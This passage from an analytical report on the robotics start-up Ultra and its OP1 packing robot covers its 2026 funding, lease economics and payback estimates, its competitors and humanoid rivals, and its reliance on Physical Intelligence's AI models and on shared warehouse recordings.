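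Ultra has disclosed very little about how the OP1 meets these requirements. *Robotics Software Engineer* mentions safety in passing, as something to preserve while reducing the delay in remote control. Ultra's job advertisements for the engineers who design and install its robots name no safety standard. Humanoid.Guide lists "Yes" under "Safe with humans" but cites no test or certificate. Standard Bots, by contrast, states on the RO1's data sheet that the arm limits its speed and force according to ISO/TS 15066 and detects collisions. Ultra may well have done the same work and given the results to its customers privately.

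Part 2 covers the robot in its surroundings, so moving an OP1 can affect its safety. The same OP1 that is safe in a quiet corner may not be safe beside an aisle with forklifts. A customer that rolls the robot to another part of the building should have the new position assessed before switching it on.

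## October 2026: the $62 million, the monthly fee and the economics of one robot

Before an OP1 packs its first order, Ultra has paid for three arms, a computer, the technicians' travel and a copy, in Brooklyn, of the customer's bench. The customer pays for most of this later through monthly fees. Placing hundreds of robots on these terms takes a lot of capital, and on 9 October 2026 Ultra announced two funding rounds that supply it.

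Framework Ventures, a San Francisco investment firm, led the $50 million Series A, and Y Combinator took part. Y Combinator and NextView Ventures had led the earlier $12 million seed round. NextView says its partner Lee Hower was backing Schwartz and Friefeld for the second time. Ultra began raising the seed money in September 2024 and has built and installed robots since then, so it has probably spent much of that money. The $50 million is therefore a better measure than the $62 million total of what the company had in late 2026.

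Older profiles of Ultra give different totals for the seed money. VCBacked's *NextView Ventures's Robotics Portfolio* lists $500,000 from September 2024, which matches Y Combinator's standard investment in each company it accepts. Standout, a recruitment site, lists $3.8 million. Both figures can be right if the seed money arrived in instalments, as it often does, and Ultra later announced the sum. In that case, about $8.2 million arrived after Standout's figure. Zero G Talent, another recruitment site, lists $17 million in two rounds, the later one in April 2025. That is $5 million more than the whole seed round. The profile also dates Ultra's founding to 2017, seven years too early, so its total deserves little weight.

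### A crypto investor moves into robots

Framework is an unusual lead investor for a robotics company. It started in 2019 and made its name in decentralised finance, which offers loans and other financial services through blockchain software instead of banks. It invested early in the crypto lender Aave and the data network Chainlink. In June 2026 it announced a fourth fund of $400 million for what it calls frontier technology, which covers AI, robotics, energy and crypto, according to Weiss (2026) in *Framework Ventures raises $400 million for fourth fund*. Framework had already invested about half of the fund by then. If its investment in Ultra came from the other half, it used at most a quarter of that money.

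Roberts and Deutscher don't quote Framework on why it chose Ultra, so only its general reasons are known. Co-founder Michael Anderson told Weiss that the firm was following the interests of the founders it works with. Weiss adds that crypto prices had been falling for months while AI companies' valuations rose, and that two of Framework's competitors had widened their funds in the same way. The other co-founder, Vance Spencer, said that "the boundaries between frontier technologies are dissolving rapidly", according to The Block's *Framework Ventures raises $400 million for fourth fund*. He expects many future companies to combine AI, blockchains and machines in the physical world, and Ultra fits the AI and robotics part of that prediction.

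Framework had also led a $60 million round for Mecka AI, a start-up that supplies data for training robots. Ultra's robots collect such data while doing paid work for customers, which may have helped attract Framework. But Framework has seven years in crypto and a short record in robotics. It has less experience judging a packing robot than a specialist investor does, so its investment is modest evidence that the robots work well.

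Ultra hasn't disclosed its valuation, revenue, fees or number of robots. Nexithon Technologies lists installations in New York, New Jersey, Georgia and Texas.

### An installation fee, then a monthly fee

After the integration fee, Ultra's customers pay a monthly fee that covers the hardware, software and support. Sacra's *CapEx to OpEx Robot Rental Model* explains the appeal of such leases with the example of Locus, whose mobile robots help warehouse workers collect items. Locus charges about $2,000 a month per robot, replacing an upfront project of $5 million to $10 million. A line manager can treat renting a robot as a staffing decision instead of seeking the board approval that such a project requires.

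Leasing moves the upfront cost to the robot maker. Suppose a robot costs $80,000 to build. If Ultra sold it at cost, it would recover that money on delivery. If Ultra leased it for $4,000 a month, it would need 20 months to collect the same amount, and it would pay for repairs and remote help during that time. Building 100 such robots to lease would require $8 million upfront.

Under a flat monthly fee, the customer pays for an idle robot until the contract ends. Ultra's risk is that the customer then returns it, so Nexithon Technologies is only partly right that leasing also leaves Ultra with the risk of idle robots. Online orders peak before Christmas, so a customer on a short contract might rent three robots in October and return two in January, when no other warehouse needs them. Ultra hasn't published its minimum contract length. A returned OP1 still has some value because it is a standard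 machine on wheels that can go to another customer, whereas equipment built into one warehouse is hard to reuse.

Schwartz told Roberts that the company had booked significant revenue and that demand had allowed it to raise prices. Customers' willingness to pay more is better evidence of demand than their praise. But Schwartz gave no amounts and didn't say whether existing customers or only new ones paid more. Start-ups often give their first customers a steep discount in exchange for patience. If Ultra had raised its price from half of a robot's cost to three quarters, it would still lose money on every lease.

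### 1,000 items a day and half a million orders

Ultra's claimed maximum of 1,000 items a day would take about six hours at the February 2026 rate of 165 items an hour. A robot working at that rate for 24 hours would handle 3,960.

Nexithon Technologies writes that the OP1 runs up to 24 hours a day. A robot that handled 1,000 items in that time would average only 42 an hour, about a quarter of the February rate. More likely, few robots run all night and the daily figure describes roughly one shift. The customer's order volume may also limit the figure. A warehouse that ships 1,000 orders a day with two items each has 2,000 items to pack, which would take one robot 12 hours at 165 an hour. Even if the robot could pack all of those orders, a second robot would have very little to do.

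Ultra says its robots have packed half a million orders, which a small fleet could have done. Ultra installed its first robots around December 2024, about 480 weekdays before the announcement, so the whole fleet averaged around 1,040 orders a weekday. If every order held one item, that is slightly more than the 1,000 items a day that Ultra says one robot can handle.

The fleet was surely much busier at the end of that period than at the beginning. If its output doubled every three months, it would have reached about 5,300 orders a day by October 2026. At an assumed 100 to 500 orders a day per robot, that would require roughly 10 to 50 robots. Slower growth would mean fewer robots, and a sudden expansion in the summer of 2026 could mean more. The estimate is rough, but it suggests Ultra had tens of robots at work, while its staff were aiming for hundreds.

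A fleet of 10 to 50 robots would bring in about $0.5 million to $2.3 million a year at an annual fee of about $47,000 per robot, the figure used in the next calculation. Series A investors often buy around a fifth of a company. If they did so here, they valued Ultra at about $250 million, more than 100 times its yearly income from fees, and paid almost entirely for growth that hadn't happened yet.

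### What the customer pays per item

In 2025 Ultra aimed to charge about what one worker costs for a single shift, Schwartz told The Next Next. The founders had gone further in their 2024 launch post on Y Combinator's site, calling their robots cheaper than human labour. Whether that is true depends on how many hours the robot works and how fast it is compared with a person.

The calculation below rests on these assumptions:

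- **Labour** costs $22.59 an hour. This is the figure that Live in the Future, a site that has analysed the costs of Figure's parcel robots, uses for a sorting worker. It consists of a wage of about $17.38 plus 30% for benefits and payroll taxes. A packer's pay should be similar, though it varies between states.
- **The fee** equals the cost of one full-time worker, paid for 2,080 hours a year. That is $46,987 a year, $3,916 a month or $181 for each of 260 working days. Ultra may have moved away from this 2025 target, especially since it has raised prices.
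- **The robot** handles either 165 items an hour without a break or 1,000 items in an eight-hour shift, which is 125 an hour.
- **The person** packs 150 items an hour, the rate that Amazon's figures imply for boxes, with one item in each.
- **Installation** is free, and there are always enough orders.

| Shifts a day | Robot at 165 items an hour | Robot at 125 items an hour | Person at 150 items an hour |
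|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.7 cents | 18.1 cents | 15.1 cents |
| 2 | 6.8 cents | 9.0 cents | 15.1 cents |
| 3 | 4.6 cents | 6.0 cents | 15.1 cents |

With one shift, a robot and a person cost about the same. Each extra shift lowers the robot's cost per item because the fee stays the same, but it doesn't lower the cost per item for people because each shift needs another worker. If a robot can handle at most 1,000 items a day, however long it runs, extra shifts bring no benefit and each item costs 18.1 cents.

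The assumed human packing rate matters even more than the number of shifts. The two packers at WebstaurantStore each handled about 32 units an hour without machines, at 71 cents a unit. The robot would be much cheaper than that even on a single shift, but they packed restaurant supplies, and a robot might have been slower with those goods too. Live in the Future assumes that people lose 20% of working time to breaks and tiredness, which would raise the human cost in the table from 15.1 to 18.8 cents.

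Ultra hasn't published a human rate for the same goods, but its customers can make the comparison themselves with a simple rule. Let r be the robot's speed divided by a person's, S the number of shifts, and h the hours of help from warehouse staff that the robot needs in each shift, for jobs such as bringing bins and refilling mailers. If the fee equals one worker's cost, the robot is cheaper when

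r > 1/S + h/8

With one hour of help per shift, the robot has to work at at least 113% of a person's speed to break even on one shift, 63% on two and 46% on three. In 2025 Schwartz said the robot was slower than people but not far behind. If that is still true, customers lose money on one shift and save money on two. A robot three times slower than a person, which Rivière and Denain consider the fast end of the usual range, would cost more than people even on three shifts.

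For instance, a robot that works at 80% of a person's speed does the work of 0.8 workers on each shift. The customer's yearly result, after the fee and the hour of help, would be:

- one shift: $37,590 − $46,987 − $5,873 = a loss of about $15,300
- two shifts: $75,180 − $46,987 − $11,747 = a saving of about $16,400
- three shifts: $112,769 − $46,987 − $17,620 = a saving of about $48,200

The third shift is the hardest to arrange. At 165 items an hour and two items an order, the robot empties about 660 bins in eight hours. That many won't fit in its 10-by-10-foot work area, so somebody has to keep bringing more. In a building that already runs at night, a worker can do this along with other tasks. If the warehouse has to pay someone to stay all night for one robot, that person costs more than the robot's packing is worth. Four or five robots could share one attendant, but few small warehouses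 have enough orders to keep that many busy all night.

The calculation also leaves out Schwartz's main selling point, that a robot is there every day. This could explain why customers would accept small savings, or even a price rise.

### What one robot earns Ultra

Ultra's side of the calculation is less certain because the company hasn't disclosed what an OP1 costs to build. Humanoid.Guide's entry on the robot, which is unreliable, lists a price of $80,000. A list price normally includes a profit, so the parts may cost less. The calculation therefore uses both $80,000 and $40,000 as possible costs per robot.

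Standard Bots' *Order picking robots* advises buyers to set aside 10% to 15% of a robot's value each year for maintenance and upgrades. At 12.5%, this comes to $10,000 a year for the more expensive robot and $5,000 for the cheaper one.

The estimate for remote help starts with $77,500, the middle of the salary range Ultra advertised for a robot pilot. Adding 30% for benefits and taxes brings the cost to $100,750 a year. If one pilot looks after ten robots, a comfortable number at the 96.4% autonomy rate Ultra published, remote help costs $10,075 a year per robot for each shift it works.

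The cost of the AI models is set at zero. *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet* (Dina, 2026) reported on 28 October that the models' supplier had no revenue so far, which suggests that Ultra paid it little or nothing for them. The partnership gives Physical Intelligence recordings from working robots.

The payback period is the time Ultra needs to recover the cost of the hardware:

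payback in years = hardware cost ÷ (yearly fee − maintenance − remote help)

For an $80,000 robot on one shift, this is 80,000 ÷ (46,987 − 10,000 − 10,075), or about three years.

| Shifts a day | Remote help per year | Payback on an $80,000 robot | Payback on a $40,000 robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10,075 | 3.0 years | 1.3 years |
| 2 | $20,150 | 4.8 years | 1.8 years |
| 3 | $30,225 | 11.8 years | 3.4 years |

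With a flat fee, extra shifts make the robot worthwhile for the customer but less profitable for Ultra, which needs pilots on duty for two or three times as many hours. The table keeps maintenance constant, so additional wear would raise Ultra's costs further. Ultra could solve this by charging for each shift or each item. Roberts mentions only a monthly fee and doesn't say whether it depends on use.

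Cheaper remote help would have a similar effect. If contractors did the work for $15 an hour, the $80,000 robot would pay for itself in 2.6 years on two shifts and 2.9 years on three. If a more reliable policy let one pilot on the original salary cover 20 robots, payback on two shifts would take three years. The autonomy rate and the pilots' pay therefore affect Ultra's profits about as much as the price of the arms.

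The first weeks at a new site are probably the most expensive. If a pilot drives the robot for a full shift every day until the policy is good enough, the pilot costs about $8,400 a month, more than twice the monthly fee. One such month would use up what an $80,000 robot working one shift earns in two normal months, though the integration fee may cover some of the pilot's cost.

If Ultra charged 20% more, the $80,000 robot on two shifts would pay for itself in about three years instead of almost five, but the customer's saving in the earlier example would fall from about $16,400 to $7,000 a year. Ultra has limited room to raise the fee further unless its robots become faster or cheaper to support.

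An AI fee, however, would lengthen the payback period. Physical Intelligence had begun to offer its models to outside developers in a trial version, but Sacra's profile of the company found no standard price per robot. If Physical Intelligence eventually charged Ultra $500 a month for each robot, the payback period on two shifts would rise from 4.8 to 7.4 years. A robot that works two shifts a day may wear out or become obsolete before then.

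These figures leave out the cost of Ultra's engineers, sales staff and field technicians. Ultra's job listings on Y Combinator's site offer salaries of up to $275,000. An engineer who earns $200,000 costs about $260,000 a year with benefits, which is the yearly surplus from ten $80,000 robots working one shift, before paying for the hardware. A fleet of 10 to 50 robots could support only a handful of such employees, so for now investors are paying for most of the development.

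### Why faster growth needs more money

Even if every lease is profitable in the end, a growing fleet uses up cash at first, because Ultra pays for new robots before the old ones have earned back their cost. If it adds g robots a month, each costing H to build and taking T months to pay for itself, then the most money it will have tied up is about

g × H × T ÷ 2

The calculation divides by two because the robots already at work earn back part of their cost while Ultra builds new ones. The low point comes after T months, when the fleet's monthly surplus covers the cost of that month's new robots.

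If Ultra adds ten robots a month at $80,000 each, and each robot pays back its cost in 36 months, the formula gives 10 × 80,000 × 36 ÷ 2 = $14.4 million. By the low point Ultra would have 360 robots in the field, which fits its goal of hundreds of deployments. The Series A could finance this and leave about $35 million for engineering, staff and other expenses over three years. At 30 robots a month, the fleet alone would require $43 million, and Ultra would have to raise more money or find a cheaper way to finance the hardware.

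Borrowing is the usual alternative. Lenders finance trucks and forklifts because they can predict the rent and resell the machine if the customer stops paying. They would want similar assurances about the OP1, such as long contracts and records of how many customers renew. Ultra's robots have been at work for less than two years, so the company can't offer much assurance yet.

### Published lease prices

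Brightpick, a robot maker with offices in Texas and Slovakia, publishes its lease terms, which is rare. Unlike the OP1, its Autopicker drives through the aisles, takes items out of storage bins and brings the collected order to a packing bench. Brightpick's *Autopicker* page lists a lease starting at $2,190 a month for each robot, including software, maintenance and round-the-clock remote support. It also advertises a starting price of $1,990, so one of the figures is probably out of date.

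The assumed fee for an OP1, $3,916 a month, is almost twice Brightpick's $2,190 per robot. But Brightpick requires at least 15 robots for at least three years, plus a setup fee of $1,000 per robot with a minimum of $70,000. Its smallest contract therefore costs about $1.25 million (15 × $2,190 × 36 + $70,000). One OP1 at the assumed fee would cost about $141,000 over the same period, plus the integration fee. A regional 3PL that wants to try a robot at a single bench could probably afford that, but Brightpick's 15-robot minimum would rule it out as a customer.

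Brightpick also guarantees throughput and uptime under its lease. This protects the customer, unlike an advertised maximum such as "up to 1,000 items a day". If Ultra's contracts contain a similar guarantee, the guaranteed number would be a better guide to what the robots can do than any figure the company has published. Engineers agree performance targets with each customer before an installation, but Ultra hasn't said what happens to the fee when a robot misses them.

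Locus charges about $2,000 a month per robot, close to Brightpick's rate, which suggests warehouses are used to paying around that much. If competition forced Ultra to cut its fee to $2,190 a month, it would need almost 13 years to recover the cost of an $80,000 robot working one shift, and about three and a half years for a $40,000 robot.

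## Autumn 2026: competitors, humanoid robots and reliance on one AI supplier

Ultra's $62 million is a modest sum for a robotics company in 2026. Standard Bots, which makes robot arms, and Humanoid, which makes human-shaped robots, each raised more than twice as much in a single round. Formic, which rents robots to factories, raised $50 million about two weeks after Ultra's Series A of the same size. All three compete with Ultra for customers or investors, and Formic is adapting models from the same AI supplier that Ultra uses.

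### Companies after the same work

Formic's business is the most similar to Ultra's. *Formic raises $50M to move factory robots beyond single tasks* (Dina, 2026) reports that Formic's customers pay one monthly fee for robots, software, maintenance and financing, with no installation fee. The robots stack goods on pallets, pack cases, load other machines and assemble kits. Formic says that its robots have worked more than 750,000 hours in live production, with 99.6% uptime, and that 97% of its customers renew.

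Ultra has much less experience. At 22 seconds an item and one or two items an order, its half a million orders would have taken about 3,000 to 6,000 hours to pack, less than 1% of Formic's total. But Formic built its current robots for specific tasks, and stacking identical cases is much easier than packing mixed orders. Formic's uptime also can't be compared with Ultra's 96.4% autonomy rate, since a robot can be running while a person helps it. Formic's renewal rate is more informative because it reflects what customers did after trying the robots, but Ultra hasn't published a renewal rate.

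Formic now wants robots that can do many tasks, and it is using its production data to adapt Physical Intelligence's models for factories. Its launch video shows a humanoid robot packing bags into a box. If that works, Formic could offer something close to Ultra's product, and it already has technicians and customers in more than 30 states. But its customers are manufacturers, so it would have to learn how 3PLs work.

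Tutor Intelligence already has a fleet of robots in warehouses for companies that make packaged consumer goods. Robotics & Automation News' *Tutor Intelligence raises $34 million to scale its AI-powered fleet* puts its total funding at $42 million, so it is the closest to Ultra in funding.

Standard Bots could be a supplier as well as a competitor, because Ultra buys standard arms. *Standard Bots raises $200M at $1bn for US robotic arms* (Dina, 2026) reports that the company's arms learn a task from a single demonstration. Ultra needed two hours of recordings for its first picking policy. One demonstration may be enough when a part always arrives in the same place, but it can hardly cover the variety of goods at a pack station. Standard Bots also said it would handle 10% of industrial deployments by the end of 2026. American companies install very roughly 35,000 industrial robots a year,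 so 10% would be about 3,500 arms. The company has not published its sales, so outsiders cannot check its progress.

Amazon stores and ships goods for other sellers, so it competes with Ultra's customers, though it doesn't sell them packing robots. Its warehouse in Kent, Washington, can handle a million items a day using mobile robots, automated packaging machines and human workers, according to *Behind the scenes of Amazon’s automated Washington warehouse* (Stroh, 2026). At full capacity, that warehouse would take about half a day to a day to handle as many items as Ultra's robots have packed in total. Amazon's scale may help Ultra, since a regional 3PL that can't afford such a building has to find another way to lower its costs.

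Humanoid, a London company, sells mainly to manufacturers. In May 2026 it signed a binding agreement to supply the German company Schaeffler with 1,000 to 2,000 robots by 2032, according to SiliconANGLE's *Humanoid raises $152M at $1.35B valuation to bring human-like robots into factories* (2026).

| Company | Work and robot | How customers pay | Latest funding | Reported deployment | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
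| Ultra | Packing, kitting and sorting; two small arms on a large one | Installation fee, then monthly | $50 million, October 2026 | More than 500,000 orders | Roberts, Deutscher |
| Formic | Palletising, case packing and kitting; robots for single tasks | One monthly fee | $50 million including debt, October 2026 | Hundreds of robots at over 100 sites | Dina |
| Standard Bots | Factory tasks; robot arms | Apparently by purchase | $200 million, June 2026 | No sales figures | Dina |
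| Tutor Intelligence | Warehouse work with consumer goods; AI-controlled robots | No terms announced with the funding | $34 million Series A | A fleet of unstated size | Robotics & Automation News |
| Humanoid | Moving and sorting parts; wheeled and walking robots | No terms announced with the funding | $152 million, July 2026 | Trial at Siemens, large order from Schaeffler | SiliconANGLE, Nexithon Technologies |
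| Amazon | Packing its own parcels; fixed machines | Not for sale | Its own money | Up to a million items a day at one site | Stroh |

None of the other five has published evidence that its robots pack mixed online orders at an ordinary bench. Ultra therefore seems to lead a narrow field, though several better-funded companies are close enough to enter it.

### The argument about human shape

Schwartz told Roberts that humanoid robots get most of the attention, while other robots have more effect in the real world. He expects humanoids to need about five more years before they spread the way Ultra's robots are spreading now. He has an obvious interest in this view, but current figures support his claim that other robots have more effect today.

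Boston Dynamics' box-unloading robot Stretch, an arm on a wheeled base, has moved more than 50 million boxes for customers. Robotics & Automation News' *Boston Dynamics says its Stretch robots have autonomously unloaded 50 million boxes* (2026) reports that the fleet now moves about 800,000 a week. At that rate, it would move 50 million boxes in about 14 months.

Humanoid robots have nothing comparable yet. In a trial at a Siemens electronics plant, a robot made by the company Humanoid moved 60 totes (plastic storage bins) an hour and succeeded in more than 90% of its attempts, according to Nexithon Technologies. At a 90% success rate, someone would have to deal with six or seven failures an hour. In China, the manufacturer UBTECH has opened a factory that can build more than 10,000 humanoids a year, but factory capacity is weak evidence of how many robots do useful work.

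Investors are putting in money more for what the robots might do in the future than for these results. Nexithon Technologies puts Figure's total funding at $1.7 billion, about 27 times Ultra's. The makers argue that warehouses were designed for human bodies, including the shelf heights and aisle widths, so a robot of the same shape should fit in without any rebuilding. They also argue that one model could do many jobs and therefore sell in large numbers, which would make it cheaper.

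The argument that one robot could do many jobs is somewhat persuasive for a small warehouse, where the busiest spot changes during the day. A robot that could fetch its own bins might also work a third shift without an attendant, which an OP1 can't do.

But fetching bins across a flat floor doesn't require legs. Humanoid makes a walking robot for cramped or changing places and a wheeled one for most industrial work, and Schaeffler ordered only the wheeled version. Robot.com, a delivery-robot company, also put its humanoid, the R-noid, on wheels. The R-noid packs orders and does other jobs. By June 2026 nearly 40 were at work for about a dozen customers, according to an article on the Chinese news site ifeng about Robot.com's work with Physical Intelligence. One packs food orders at a golf course in New York.

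These robots and the OP1 all have two arms above a wheeled base, so the two camps' designs are more alike than their slogans suggest. The practical difference is that the others can drive themselves. Maven Robotics, which also makes wheeled two-armed robots, emerged from secrecy in September 2026 with $100 million. It reports at least 99% uptime over 16-hour shifts at a large consumer-goods company, according to Nexithon Technologies. Self-driving wheeled robots like Maven's may be a greater threat to Ultra than walking robots.

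Price could also matter soon. Feather Robotics has announced a humanoid for $29,990, or about $830 a month if it lasts three years, excluding support. The estimated fee for an OP1 is $3,916 a month, including support. But the humanoid would also have to be fast enough. If it worked at a third of the OP1's speed, a warehouse would need three humanoids, at a total price of about $90,000, and three benches to match one OP1.

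GXO's agreement with Apptronik will test Schwartz's forecast, because GXO is a 3PL and packing is one of the jobs in the trials. The trials begin in 2027, and the first regular deployment should follow in North America late that year, according to Robotics & Automation News. Such plans often slip, but if Apptronik meets all its targets, up to 1,000 humanoids could be at work by late 2030, about a year before Schwartz's five-year forecast ends.

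The date matters to Ultra because, by the earlier estimate, an $80,000 robot working one or two shifts takes three to five years to pay for itself. Robots that Ultra installs in early 2027 would have roughly paid for themselves by the end of 2031, but those it installs in 2029 might face cheaper and more versatile competitors before they have paid for themselves.

### Physical Intelligence opens its models to everyone

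According to Roberts, Ultra builds and installs the robots but relies on Physical Intelligence for the AI. Yet Ultra has also tried to hire people to do AI work in-house. Its job advertisement *Machine Learning Scientist*, which was online in June 2026, offered $150,000 to $275,000 a year for someone to train vision-language-action models on simulations and recordings from Ultra's robots, and to make the models respond quickly on computers at the robot.

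The advertisement indicates that Ultra wants enough in-house knowledge to judge a supplier's models and perhaps to switch. It doesn't prove that Ultra is building a replacement, because fine-tuning a Physical Intelligence model and finding out which recordings improve it require the same skills.

On 13 October 2026, four days after Ultra's funding announcement, Physical Intelligence opened its latest models to outside developers. The company's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) describes the Pi API, an online trial service. A developer uploads recordings, and the company's computers fine-tune a model on them. The robot then sends its camera images to a data centre, which returns the movements. The developer studies the failures, records more demonstrations and repeats the process.

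With the service, a new company can skip much of the work that Ultra's founders did in their first months in 2024, when they built the equivalent tools themselves. Almond, which makes a two-armed robot, used the service for four days and got a model that could smooth the edges of a machined part. That is a simpler job than packing an order, and Physical Intelligence published no success rate for it.

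The launch post lists Ultra as both a close partner of Physical Intelligence and a company with early access to the service. Formic and robot.com also have early access, so Ultra does not have exclusive access to the technology. The post seems to be the latest substantial news of Ultra's work. The company apparently did not announce further funding or name any new customers between mid-October and early December 2026.

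Running the model in a data centre also makes the robots depend on a network connection. Three compressed images of about 50 kilobytes each, sent twice a second, take up about 2.4 megabits a second, which fits easily into the OP1's 10-megabit connection. But each of π0's action chunks covers only about a second, so if the connection dropped, the arms would run out of instructions almost at once, and the remote pilots would lose contact too. Physical Intelligence acknowledges that some early users had network problems. It ran most of the examples from its data centre but didn't say whether Ultra's were among them.

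### A $20 billion supplier without revenue

Physical Intelligence's valuation has risen much faster than any published measure of its business. Investors valued it at $2.4 billion in November 2024 and $5.6 billion a year later, according to Sacra. Roberts used the $5.6 billion figure in October 2026, when it was already out of date. Dina, citing Bloomberg, reported a valuation of $11.5 billion from earlier in 2026 and talks for a new round at about $20 billion. Bloomberg's sources said the company wanted to raise at least $1 billion and had no revenue yet.

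A supplier with that much money is unlikely to close soon, but its investors will eventually expect large sales. If they want $1 billion a year, a twentieth of the valuation, Physical Intelligence would need about 167,000 robots on its service at $500 a month each. Ultra probably has between 10 and 50, which would bring in at most $300,000 a year. So Physical Intelligence has a strong incentive to sell to Ultra's competitors, and Ultra has little bargaining power as a paying customer, though it has more to offer as a source of recordings from real warehouses.

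Physical Intelligence's future prices are unknown. 钛媒体's *机器人领域的OpenAI，来了？*, a Chinese business article about the new service, notes that the company has published no price list and that developers have to apply for access. One entrepreneur in the article expects robot makers to pay for tests but to find a permanent fee too expensive, because it would use up the savings from replacing workers. He was talking mainly about China, where wages are lower, but a permanent fee would reduce Ultra's margins too.

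A supplier can also change its priorities. Amazon hired part of the team at Covariant, which supplied AI for warehouse robots, and set out to build Covariant's technology into its own machines. Covariant promised to keep serving its dozens of other customers, but some of the people behind the product now worked for Amazon. Nothing suggests that Physical Intelligence plans a similar deal.

Ultra has some protection against these risks. Physical Intelligence has published the code and trained weights of π0 and, later, π0.5, so anyone can run them without its service. Ultra has used both models. If it had to return to π0.5, its robots would fail more often and it would need a larger remote team, but the robots could keep working.

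Ultra could also change suppliers. Skild AI, which sells similar software, reached a valuation of $14 billion in January 2026 and said in September that its annualised revenue had passed $100 million, according to Dina. To switch, Ultra would have to fine-tune and test a new model for every job, which would be easiest if it kept all its recordings in a form that any model can learn from.

### What a competitor could copy

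A competitor could buy similar arms, fine-tune the same models and offer a monthly lease. Physical Intelligence trained one version of π0.6 on Ultra's warehouse recordings, but hasn't said whether it also used them to train the models in the new service. If it did, competitors would start with a policy that has already learned something about mailers and label printers.

Ultra's customer relationships are harder to copy. A warehouse manager with a working robot has little reason to repeat the preparations with a new supplier. But customers can easily leave when their lease runs out, and a customer with one Ultra robot can try a competitor's at the next bench.

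Ultra's skill at installation is also valuable, and the company is trying to make it less dependent on individuals. Built In NYC's *Ultra (ultra.tech)* lists a job in which the engineer who prepares an installation also writes down the solution for the field teams. Formic's chief executive, Saman Farid, called building a capable robot and making it productive in a real factory "two very different challenges", in a statement that Dina quotes. Formic has already met the second challenge at more than 100 sites, so Ultra's skill protects it better against new start-ups than against Formic.

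Ultra's recordings give it a limited advantage. A competitor with ten robots on two shifts would need only four to eight weeks to match the 3,000 to 6,000 hours that Ultra's robots have spent packing orders. It would first have to persuade warehouses to take ten unproven robots and hire pilots to drive them while the policy learned, and its recordings would cover fewer products and sites. Ultra's lead comes mainly from having robots in many different warehouses, which took time and trust to achieve, and it can extend that lead only by adding more warehouses.

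### Who controls the recordings

Whether Ultra can keep its recordings from competitors depends on its unpublished contracts with its customers and Physical Intelligence. Ultra and Physical Intelligence both want the recordings for training. Warehouse operators, brands and shoppers also have an interest in them, because the images show the inside of the warehouse, the brands' possibly unreleased products, and labels with shoppers' names and addresses.

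Like Ultra, Boston Dynamics learns from data recorded at customers' sites. It tells customers in its *Stretch Privacy Notice* that it uses the logs they send from their robots for technical analysis and to improve its products. A warehouse operator that accepts such terms gets a better robot in return, but it may be less willing to accept them if the same data also trains a model that another company sells to its competitors. Ultra therefore needs its customers' permission for two separate uses, its own training and Physical Intelligence's.

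It is unclear whether Ultra could keep its fine-tuned models if its contract with Physical Intelligence ended. Developers who use the Pi API run their models on Physical Intelligence's computers, so a company that left the service would presumably keep its recordings but might lose the model it had trained on them. Ultra began working with Physical Intelligence before the service existed and may have better terms.

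An engineer called Gashero in the Chinese article warns that a robot maker that uploads its data could end up giving away its advantage to improve a model that serves all its competitors. He expects the strongest companies to keep their best data to themselves. Ultra chose to share its data, which was reasonable for a company of its size. Its robots have packed for fewer hours in total than the 10,000 hours of data Physical Intelligence used to train π0 in 2024, so Ultra could not have trained a comparable model alone. It gained a faster robot and apparently paid little or nothing for the models.

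The trade will look less favourable if Ultra reaches its goal of hundreds of deployments. With 300 robots on one shift, it would record more than 600,000 hours of data a year. Ultra would then have enough data to train its own packing model, and much more to lose by sharing that data.
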